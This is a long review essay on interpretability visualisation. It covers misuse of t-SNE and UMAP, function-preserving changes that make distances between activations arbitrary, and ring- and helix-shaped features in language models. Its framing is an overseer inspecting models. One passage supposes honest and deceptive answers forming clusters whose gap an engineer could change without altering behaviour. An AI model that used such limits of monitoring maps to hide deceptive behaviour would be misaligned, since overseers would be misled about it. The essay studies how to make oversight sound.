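*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers on visual analysis. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44% of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling for judging distances, densities and how far apart groups are. Many of the papers used t-SNE and UMAP for these judgements too.

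Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest some reasons. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, and four of them didn't know what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method. The sample is small. The review also judged papers only by their choice of method, because almost none reported their settings.

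Researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business may misuse dimensionality reduction in a different way. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that they use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. But they often use maps to confirm ideas as well as to find them, which can lead to bias or spurious conclusions.

Researchers also disagree about how well t-SNE shows outliers. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, whereas Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool for detecting them. Both could be right, because t-SNE may clearly separate a stray point from a nearby cluster while hiding how far a remote point lies from the rest of the data. An overseer looking for rare, unusual activations should therefore check a PCA map too, or rank the activations by their distance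 to their nearest neighbours.

Critics and defenders mostly agree that the maps are useful for exploring data. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to test whatever they find by experiment. The main dispute is about showing the maps to other people. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but warns that it easily leads to misinterpretation. Nylund and colleagues describe a well-known case, a UMAP plot from a project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans. The plot showed neat clusters coloured by self-reported race, and critics said it falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

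De Bodt and colleagues argue that published maps make science more transparent, because few readers will download a dataset but many will examine a picture of it. They add that clustering algorithms attract less criticism than maps, though these algorithms also require subjective choices and arguably distort the data more by forcing every point into a group. They accept that a misleading picture is hard to forget. An overseer should therefore not present a gap between two clusters as evidence that a model is safe.

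### Marking the unreliable parts

Software can also show viewers where a map is wrong. CheckViz divides the background into cells, one around each dot, and colours them to show false and missing neighbours. Its drawbacks, according to Ros and colleagues, are that isolated dots get large, eye-catching cells and that viewers may think the colour describes the empty space when it describes only the dot. Their own display colours the triangles of the Gap Index red for stretched regions and blue for compressed ones.

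Other displays show how stable the map is. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) scores individual points by how the map responds to small changes in the data. Nylund and colleagues combine many runs, for example by drawing an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moves between runs. They have not yet tested whether this helps readers.

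Heulot and colleagues tested a display that colours the map according to each point's distance, in the original space, from the dot under the user's mouse. A false neighbour appears as a dark patch close to the mouse, and a missing neighbour as a pale patch far away. Twenty-four data analysts answered questions about eight datasets with 16 to 960 dimensions, using the plain map and then the coloured one.

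The colours improved accuracy by about 16 percentage points when people judged whether a dot was an outlier, and by 35 points when they judged whether two sets of dots belonged to the same cluster. On the hardest cluster questions, which involved false or missing neighbours, the gain was 74 points. Accuracy with the plain map was very low on these questions, and the lowest score in the experiment was about 5%. Guessing at a yes-or-no question gives 50%, so the plain map misled people rather than just leaving them unsure.

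The analysts were no more confident with the colours than without them, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the map had misled them. They also took about twice as long with the colours. Counting all the clusters took them three times as long and was no more accurate, probably because they had to remember a different pattern of colours for every dot they visited.

Everyone used the plain map first, so practice may account for part of the 74-point gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Heulot and colleagues also chose only datasets in which the original distances matched the known groups. Without that match, the colours would have been accurate but unhelpful, and researchers dispute whether distances between a model's activations mean anything.

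## Whether activations have distances and angles to display

The errors described so far can all be checked against either the layout of a physical scene or the distances between points in the original space. For activations, those original distances are themselves in doubt. Two versions of a model can give the same output for every input even though the distances and angles between their activations differ, so the metric may partly be a choice made by whoever creates the display.

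### Same outputs, different distances

Suppose a layer produces an activation h, and the next step multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to get Wh. An engineer picks any invertible matrix D, meaning one whose effect another matrix, D⁻¹, can undo. The engineer then replaces h with h′ = Dh and W with W′ = WD⁻¹. The result is

W′h′ = WD⁻¹Dh = Wh

Every later step receives the same numbers as before, so the output can't change.

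The angles between activations can change without changing what the model computes. Suppose activations have two numbers, x and y, and the next step computes 2x + 3y. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at 90 degrees. A shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) leaves the first direction unchanged and moves the second to (1, 1), so the angle between them is now 45 degrees. If the next step becomes 2x + y, the model computes what it did before. For example, the activation that was at (0, 1) gave 3, and at its new position, (1, 1), it still gives 3.

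Rescaling can also change which point is nearest. Of the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first is nearer to (0, 0). If D is diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the points move to (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the second is nearer. The next step becomes (2/3)x + 3y, so the outputs don't change. If D multiplied the first coordinate by 1,000 instead, that coordinate would hold nearly all the variance, and a PCA map would show mostly that coordinate.

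Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, used two small image-classification networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. Cain multiplied the activations of a hidden layer by a matrix and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine of the angle between two activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, changed by an average of 0.133 for the digits and 0.050 for the photographs.

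Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged about 0.72 in both experiments. Two lists of ten with that score share about 8.4 neighbours, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not the roughly 28% that Cain infers.

A pure rotation preserved the cosines, but the effect grew as the matrix stretched the space more unevenly. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, 37% of the photographs got a new nearest neighbour. Cain chose these matrices, so the results show how much the geometry can change without affecting predictions, not how much two separately trained networks would differ.

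### Which layers allow the change

The derivation holds only if the next step is linear. Many networks instead apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so later layers still receive different inputs. If the shear comes first, it moves the two activations to (0, −1) and (−2, −1). The ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), and no change to the later weights can recover the difference.

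Cain inserted D into trained networks as an extra operation, but an engineer who may change only existing weights can produce Dh for every D only if the step that produces h is also linear. If that step is a ReLU, the engineer can't produce the shear but can still triple one coordinate, because tripling a ReLU's input triples its output.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show that the same architecture allows different changes in different places. They therefore argue that researchers must say where in a model they read an activation.

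For each token, an attention head computes two short lists of numbers, a query and a key. To score how much one token should draw on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give a score of 5. If an engineer triples the first coordinate of every query and divides the first coordinate of every key by 3, they become (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the score is still 5. In plain attention, any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries without changing any score, as long as the keys are changed to match. No fixed rule for measuring angles or distances between keys gives the same results after all these changes.

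Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates by an amount that depends on the token's position. The engineer can then only rotate and scale each pair separately. For keys with 128 numbers, that leaves 128 adjustable quantities instead of 16,384. But one pair can still grow while another shrinks, so the distances and angles remain arbitrary.

Yao and colleagues give the practical example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys based on the cosines between keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens' keys in two versions of a model that behave identically without it.

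One distance that avoids this problem is the average squared change in attention score when one key replaces another, taken over the queries that the model actually produces. Suppose the queries (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally common. Replacing the key (0, 0) with (1, 0) changes the scores by 2 and 0, so the mean square is 2. Replacing it with (0, 2) changes them by 0 and 1, so the mean square is 0.5. By this measure, (0, 2) is closer to (0, 0) than (1, 0) is, although it is farther away in a straight line. Stretching the keys and shrinking the queries to match changes neither figure. A map of keys could use this distance, but the map would depend on which inputs supplied the queries.

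### Rotations of the residual stream

The changes to queries and keys do not affect the residual stream, the source of the activations in many maps. Most transformers also normalise the stream before each layer uses it, which rules out most other changes.

RMSNorm, a common normalisation method, divides an activation by a measure of its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. If we ignore the gains and divide by the length itself, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an engineer first triples the first coordinate, the activation is (9, 4), which normalises to about (0.91, 0.41). Dividing the first coordinate by 3 to undo the tripling then gives (0.30, 0.41), about half of what the next layer should receive. For the activation (5, 0), the same procedure gives a third of the right value. The correction differs from one activation to the next, so no fixed change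 to the weights can make it.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, claim that the freedom to apply any invertible matrix extends from the last layer to every hidden layer, because the residual stream adds up contributions and matrix multiplication is linear. The claim can't hold exactly in a model with normalisation layers. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) likewise warns that such symmetries are exact only in idealised models.

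Rotating an activation before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it afterward, because rotation doesn't change the activation's length. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses this to rotate a language model's whole residual stream without changing the model's output. To do this, the engineer has to apply the same rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, as *ARO* (2026) describes.

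The gains complicate this because they scale coordinates by different amounts. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains stay where they are and differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that work are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. To use any other rotation, an engineer must first move the gains into the next layer's weights. This leaves the residual stream unchanged but rescales the activations between the normalisation and the next weights by different amounts in different coordinates, so a map of those activations could change.

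Older models often use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. It turns both (3, 4, 2) and (13, 14, 12) into (0, 1, −1) before dividing. The layers that write to the stream could therefore add the same amount to every coordinate without changing the output, so distances along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) are arbitrary. An overseer can remove this problem by subtracting each activation's average from its coordinates before drawing the map. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) states that the rotations LayerNorm directly allows are those that leave this direction in place.

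If every layer writes numbers twice as large, the stream doubles in size and the normalisation cancels the difference, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Absolute distances in the stream are therefore arbitrary, but their ratios aren't.

Rotating or resizing the residual stream does not change which activations are neighbours or the shape of the cloud. A PCA map would look the same apart from its scale and possibly a mirror reversal, and t-SNE and UMAP would receive the same relative distances. The argument that activations have no fixed geometry is therefore much weaker for the residual stream than for queries and keys. Straight-line distance may still be a poor guide to which differences matter, because later layers may be insensitive to some directions and respond strongly to small differences in others.

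Rotation scrambles the individual coordinates, and engineers have practical reasons to do it. *QuaRot* (2024), for example, rotates models so they can run with four-bit numbers. If a company deployed such a copy, an overseer's map of the stream would look almost the same as for the original, but an SAE trained on the original wouldn't work until someone rotated its weights too.

### What survives each change

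The table extends Yao and colleagues' audit of quantities that researchers commonly report. Everything in a row also survives the changes in the rows below it.

| Change | Where an engineer can make it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Queries and keys in plain attention | Whether points share a line or plane; whether lines are parallel; ratios of lengths in one direction; whether a flat boundary separates two groups |
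| Rotation and uniform resizing | Residual stream, with the gains moved | Angles; nearest neighbours; the main directions of a PCA and their shares of the variance |
| Rotation alone | Residual stream, with the gains moved | Distances; lengths; an SAE's reconstruction error |
| Reordering and sign flips | Residual stream, with the gains in place | The sizes of individual coordinates, though not their order |

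A probe reads a concept from an activation by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates, so the probe's weights look like a direction. But when D multiplies activations and feature directions, the weights must change in the opposite way to keep the probe's readings the same. Suppose a feature and its probe are both (1, 1), so the angle between them is zero. If D is diag(3, 1), the feature becomes (3, 1), the probe becomes (1/3, 1), and the angle becomes 53 degrees. A map that shows feature directions and probe weights as the same kind of dot therefore relies on a metric to compare them.

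Even a perfect probe reveals little about the angles between features. Two features at (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are less than a degree apart, and most maps would draw them as one dot. Yet the probe (1, −100) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the probe (0, 100) gives the reverse. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this can happen in general. Different features do have to be nearly at right angles if feature directions and probes must all have lengths near 1, but a condition on length already assumes a metric.

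Parallel lines are safer to display than distances or angles. In some language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove that if two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, their final activations match up to an invertible linear map, once we ignore any parts that don't affect the output. Under suitable conditions, properties like this parallelism hold in all models that assign the same probabilities or in none of them.

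The metric also affects which features an SAE finds, since training penalises the straight-line distance between an activation and its reconstruction. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports results for SAEs trained on whitened activations, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. These SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately but scored better on several measures of interpretability. The choice of metric can therefore change which dots appear on a map of features, as well as their positions.

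### Choosing a metric by a rule

Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice. One advantage is that multiplying the activations by D before whitening them doesn't change the resulting distances. But those distances depend on which inputs are in the sample, and whitening can amplify noise. In Cain's digit network, the variance ranged from about 0.015 in the weakest direction to 36.6 in the strongest, so whitening stretched the weakest about 49 times as much as the strongest. Whitened activations also have the same variance in every direction, so PCA can't identify directions of greatest spread.

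A language model picks its next word by multiplying its final activation by a vector for each word in its vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the usual training objective depends only on the resulting probabilities. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the final activations by its inverse transpose leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour any one way of measuring distances and angles.

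Park and colleagues propose using a metric, the causal inner product, that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". To estimate the metric, Park and colleagues assume that knowing a randomly chosen vocabulary word's value for one such concept tells us almost nothing about its value for the other. Under that assumption, whitening the word vectors gives a suitable metric.

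Suppose "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0), and the step from English to French is (1, 1), so they are 45 degrees apart. The covariance matrix of these four vectors has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse, M, has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). In the new metric, the product of two vectors u and v is uᵀMv. For the two steps it is 4 × 1 − 4 × 1 = 0, so they are at right angles, and each has length 2.

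The rule doesn't fully determine the metric. A metric on 4,096 dimensions has 8,390,656 adjustable numbers, and requiring 4,096 concepts to be at right angles to one another fixes all but 4,096 of them. Park and colleagues chose the rest for convenience and acknowledge that they have no principle for the choice.

In a test of the metric on a version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of 27 concepts had a consistent direction. Most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions tended to be related concepts, such as different verb endings.

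A serious objection to this evidence is that the calculation in the small example would give the same right angle if the four vectors belonged to "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on a later paper that used the same metric. They found near-right angles for categories made of random words, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. The near-right angles appeared even when they replaced the model's word vectors with random ones.

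In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. We should therefore expect near-right angles by default. Some of the exceptions could also arise by default, because related concepts share words. If "walk", "walks" and "walking" had random vectors of equal length, the step from "walk" to "walks" and the step from "walk" to "walking" would have a cosine of about 0.5, because both start at "walk".

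Better evidence for the metric comes from experiments that change the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues used the metric to convert the male-to-female direction among words into a change to the final activation. After the prompt "Long live the", a large enough change made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In similar tests, the change did not affect the choice between "king" and "King". But the metric may not help much elsewhere. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested a method for transferring concept vectors from one space to another and found that whitening them with the causal inner product gave no benefit across 17 models and four language pairs (p = 0.95).

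The theory also covers only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn against using it to justify claims about intermediate layers, which overseers often want to see. Hu and colleagues propose a metric for those layers, computed from the learned features so that the features are nearly at right angles to each other. This is another form of whitening, so the same objection seems to apply. Overseers do not yet have a well-tested rule for choosing a metric.

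### One trained model has one geometry

An overseer might reply that none of this matters in practice. Other versions of the model are possible, but people run only the one that training produced, and its activations have definite distances and angles.

Training may also favour some geometries over others. Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to put independent concepts nearly at right angles in the ordinary metric, even though the objective doesn't require it. Penalties on large weights could have a similar effect. If a coordinate has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, their squares add up to 2. Tripling the first and dividing the second by 3 doesn't change the output but raises the sum to about 9.1, so a penalty on squared weights would favour the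 original.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular model is a fact about that model. But they argue that if a function-preserving change would alter a distance, that distance is a fact about the stored weights and isn't enough to show what the model computes. They also say researchers should check that a distance stays the same across several training runs before attributing it to anything more general than one run.

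This answer is weaker against overseers than against researchers looking for general laws, because an overseer may care about only one model, but the overseer still cares about what that model will do. Suppose honest and deceptive answers form two clusters on a map of keys. An engineer could shrink or widen the gap between them without changing any of the model's answers, so the width of the gap doesn't measure how differently the model treats the two clusters. The overseer would have to test that directly, for example by moving an activation from one cluster towards the other and checking whether the output changes.

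The reply also fails when an overseer compares two models. Each model has its own coordinates, and even two models that behave identically may differ by a rotation of the residual stream. That rotation alone could make the activations form one cluster per model on a joint map. The overseer would first have to align the two spaces, or use a measure that doesn't depend on the rotation.

### Comparison with the ambiguity of depth

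The mathematics resembles that of depth perception. Stretching or skewing a scene along the line of sight is an invertible linear map, and a change in lighting or rotation speed can compensate for it in the image, much as the next weights can compensate for an invertible matrix D applied to the activations. Both transformations preserve affine properties such as flatness, but not angles.

A sculpture has a true depth that someone can measure by walking around it with a ruler, so Todd and Bressan could score their observers' answers as right or wrong. No further input can settle which version of the queries and keys is correct, because all the versions give the same output for every input. Inspecting the model reveals which version its developers happen to have stored. Stereo, rotation or a better headset can help an overseer see that version's geometry accurately, but the geometry remains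 arbitrary.

The two problems can occur together. Suppose a map of keys contains a ring, and an overseer wants to know whether it is a circle or a long ellipse. People judge this badly from a rotating cloud of points. For keys, the model's behaviour also doesn't determine the answer, because an engineer could turn one shape into the other without changing that behaviour. A ring in the residual stream does have a definite shape, which software could measure, though the overseer may still misjudge it by eye.

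Most of the judgements that people make well from moving pictures, such as whether dots lie in one plane, stay correct after a change of coordinates. This helps only if the display uses a linear projection, because t-SNE and UMAP can bend a plane or break it up. PCA is linear, but the directions it keeps depend on the metric.

An overseer could instead plot each activation by the readings of two probes, one on each axis. If D changes the activations and the probes change to match, the readings and the plot stay the same. However, the plot can show only concepts for which the overseer already has a probe. Training the probes can also reintroduce the metric, because a common way of fitting them penalises large weights and, as Yao and colleagues note, that penalty depends on the coordinates.

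## Shapes inside language models that can be drawn

Spatial displays are most useful when a concept occupies only a few of a model's dimensions and has a definite shape there. Dimension reduction then loses little information, and the shape can show an overseer how the model arranges the concept's values. Several language models contain such shapes, including rings for the days of the week and a curve for counting characters. Showing that a model computes with a shape is harder than finding the shape.

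### Rings for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They expected an SAE to represent such a feature with many dictionary directions at small angles to one another, so they grouped similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, an open model, also had circles for days and months.

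The clearest circles were usually in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the concept was present, which changed the circle's radius, so the whole shape was more like a cone. A standard PCA plot of the first two components would have shown the cone from the side.

Engels and colleagues also scored each group on whether it was truly two-dimensional, meaning that no rotation splits it into two independent parts or two parts that never occur together. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable, and it is unclear whether such shapes are rare or the method misses them. Lee and colleagues list some shapes from other studies, such as spirals for numbers and for the periodic table, but most of the concepts they list lie along straight directions.

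### Seven days in four dimensions

A ring can extend beyond one plane. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) point out in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the usual top-down view of Mistral's representations of days and months hides how the points vary along a third component.

Suppose Monday has the angle θ = 0 and each later day adds a seventh of a turn, about 51 degrees. A model places each day at

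(cos θ, sin θ, ½ cos 2θ, ½ sin 2θ)

| Day | Angle in the first plane | Angle in the second plane |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 0° |
| Tuesday | 51° | 103° |
| Wednesday | 103° | 206° |
| Thursday | 154° | 309° |
| Friday | 206° | 51° |
| Saturday | 257° | 154° |
| Sunday | 309° | 257° |

The first two coordinates place the days in order around a circle. The other two go around twice per week, so the order on their circle is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, with Monday between Thursday and Friday. Both pictures are correct projections of the same seven points, and both show evenly spaced dots on a circle.

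In the full four-dimensional space, Monday is 1.17 from Tuesday and 2.00 from Thursday. In the second plane, Monday is 0.78 from Tuesday but only 0.43 from Thursday, so Thursday is a false neighbour. PCA would project onto the first plane, which holds 80% of the variance.

A 3D plot of the first three coordinates puts the days on a saddle-shaped loop, like the edge of a Pringles crisp. From above, the loop looks like a circle. Viewed along the second axis, it looks like an open U, because Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday. Rotating the plot reveals the loop, so simulated 3D helps here, although it still omits the fourth coordinate.

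Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix keeps a closed loop closed and its points in order, but it can change the loop's roundness and the spacing of the points. In the first plane alone, the distances from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday are both 0.87. Tripling the first coordinate turns the circle into an ellipse and changes those distances to 1.37 and 2.55. Rotation and resizing, the transformations usually allowed in the residual stream, would leave the circle round.

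Seven separate dots don't show the loop that joins them. If the last two coordinates become four times as large, PCA projects the dots onto the second plane, and Monday's nearest neighbours in all four dimensions become Thursday and Friday. Someone who joined each dot to its nearest neighbours would then draw the week in the wrong order. The true path would be much easier to follow for a concept with many intermediate values, such as the 365 dates of a year.

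### Where the curves come from

The extra pair of coordinates has a basis in how often months appear together in ordinary text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that in a collection of Wikipedia articles, January appears near February and December more often than near August. If how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, each row in a table of these frequencies is the previous row shifted by one place. Such a table is a sum of waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on.

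Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that simple word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from these frequencies, turn each wave into a pair of coordinates like (cos θ, sin θ). If the frequencies fall exponentially with the interval, their formula gives a second pair at least half as large as the first, so the ½ in the example is realistic. They also found matching shapes inside large language models. The month circle remained even after they removed every sentence containing two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

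Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how the months of the year are arranged in two planes of word vectors derived from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second. Theory predicts 30 and 60 degrees, which would put January on top of July in the second plane.

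Modell and colleagues argue more generally that if a concept's values and their directions in the model correspond one to one and without jumps, the representation must be connected in the same way as the concept. A colour wheel becomes a loop, and a timeline becomes an open curve. If the similarity of nearby directions also depends only on how far apart the values are, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the values.

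GPT-2's representations of years followed the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart. Distances along the curve fitted well (correlation 0.99) after Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. They tried this scale after an even one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

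Under these explanations, statistics of the training text could produce a ring that the model never uses to add days or months, so a ring by itself is poor evidence of how a model works. GPT-2 has the rings, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about adding days and 10 of 144 about adding months. Random guessing would get about 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right.

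### Does the model compute with the ring?

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did better on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 31 and 29 right answers out of 49. On months they got 125 and 143 out of 144. Engels and colleagues could therefore test whether moving a point on the ring changed the answer:

1. They trained a linear probe to read the day's position on the circle from the activation.
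2. They moved that position from, say, Monday's place to Thursday's.
3. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts.
4. They measured how far the model's preference shifted to the answer for Thursday.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The third step removes other information about the day that the model might have used instead. When Engels and colleagues tried other positions inside and outside Mistral's circle, the angle largely determined the answer.

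This is good evidence that later layers read the day from the ring, but it doesn't show that the model adds two days by moving two places around the ring. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses another method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into unrelated month questions. When they did this at layer 18, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Copying from month questions into ordinary sums made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. A ring for the answer didn't reliably appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 performed most of the addition, and switching them off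 cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

Those neurons do use circles, but the circles repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, for example, rather than every 12 months. An overseer who saw the ring of months and inferred that the model counts around it would be wrong.

The gaps between days are also easy to misread. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the representations of the seven days in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the curve made the model's answers pass through the days in order, but moving it in a straight line made them jump between days that aren't adjacent. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences between the model's answers (0.99) than straight-line distances did (0.89).

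Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) that this smoothness comes from working so close to the output. When they moved activations around the ring in layer 2 of the same model, its predictions changed little near each day and rapidly in between, like a staircase. The steps weakened but didn't disappear when they excluded the names of days from the predictions.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the ring represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the ring represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between days, and that "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02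 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the ring's centre. A dot between Monday and Tuesday therefore probably doesn't mean late Monday or "Monday or Tuesday".

The ring is much more scattered in ordinary text. In web excerpts that ended with the name of a day, activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart, so a plain map would show overlapping clouds. Most of the scatter arose because earlier words shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues swapped each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. An overseer could do the same, but would first have to decide to look for days of the week.

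### Counting characters along a curve

The best evidence that a model computes with a curved shape comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how the model decides where to break lines in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

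Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for every count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages formed a continuous curve that looked like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. A single 3D plot therefore can't show the whole curve.

A linear probe can read the count accurately (R² = 0.985), so an overseer who wants only the count doesn't need the curve. The curve helps the model keep neighbouring counts distinct. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be very close together or require activations of very different lengths. A curve in six dimensions can separate them using activations of similar length, but it has to bend back on itself, which makes the activations for some distant counts slightly similar.

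Removing the main dimensions of the curve greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional position for that count with the average position for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The model compares the curve for the character count with a second curve for the width of earlier lines. Certain attention heads rotate the two into alignment. Before the rotation, the cosine between a count and a width is at most about 0.25. After it, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, so the head responds as the line fills up. Unlike the attention score, the cosine depends on the coordinates chosen for queries and keys. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads with different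 offsets resolve this ambiguity, much as a second viewpoint resolves ambiguity about depth.

The result may not carry over fully to other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a later line-breaking experiment in which removing a three-dimensional helix that represents the count had little effect within the main range of line widths, but increased errors as lines grew wider.

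### One curve, many features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) divide these curves into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that covered the 150 character counts, including one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features rebuilds the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch. In dilution, many features overlap and no small group is enough to rebuild the curve.

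They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known curve, they selected features one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. With capture, the reconstruction should stop improving once there are about as many features as the curve has dimensions. It kept improving well beyond that point, which indicates dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

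A map with one dot per feature therefore hides the curve. The dots for a ring of days might have sensible labels, such as "Wednesday", without showing that they belong to a ring, and they may not be close together. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that the angles between feature directions didn't show which features belonged to the same concept. The test was small, with three features for each concept, and Engels and colleagues had found their circles using such angles. But the result may help explain why they found so few.

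Which features are active together was a better guide. Bhalla and colleagues recorded each feature as s = 1 when active and s = −1 when inactive, then fitted a model in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum covers each pair of features once. Each h accounts for how often a feature is active. Each J is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Features that cover different parts of a ring can have a strongly negative J, so a map that puts dots together only when their features are active together would separate them. Grouping features by the strength of J, whatever its sign, recovered the curves for temperature and colour and revealed an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

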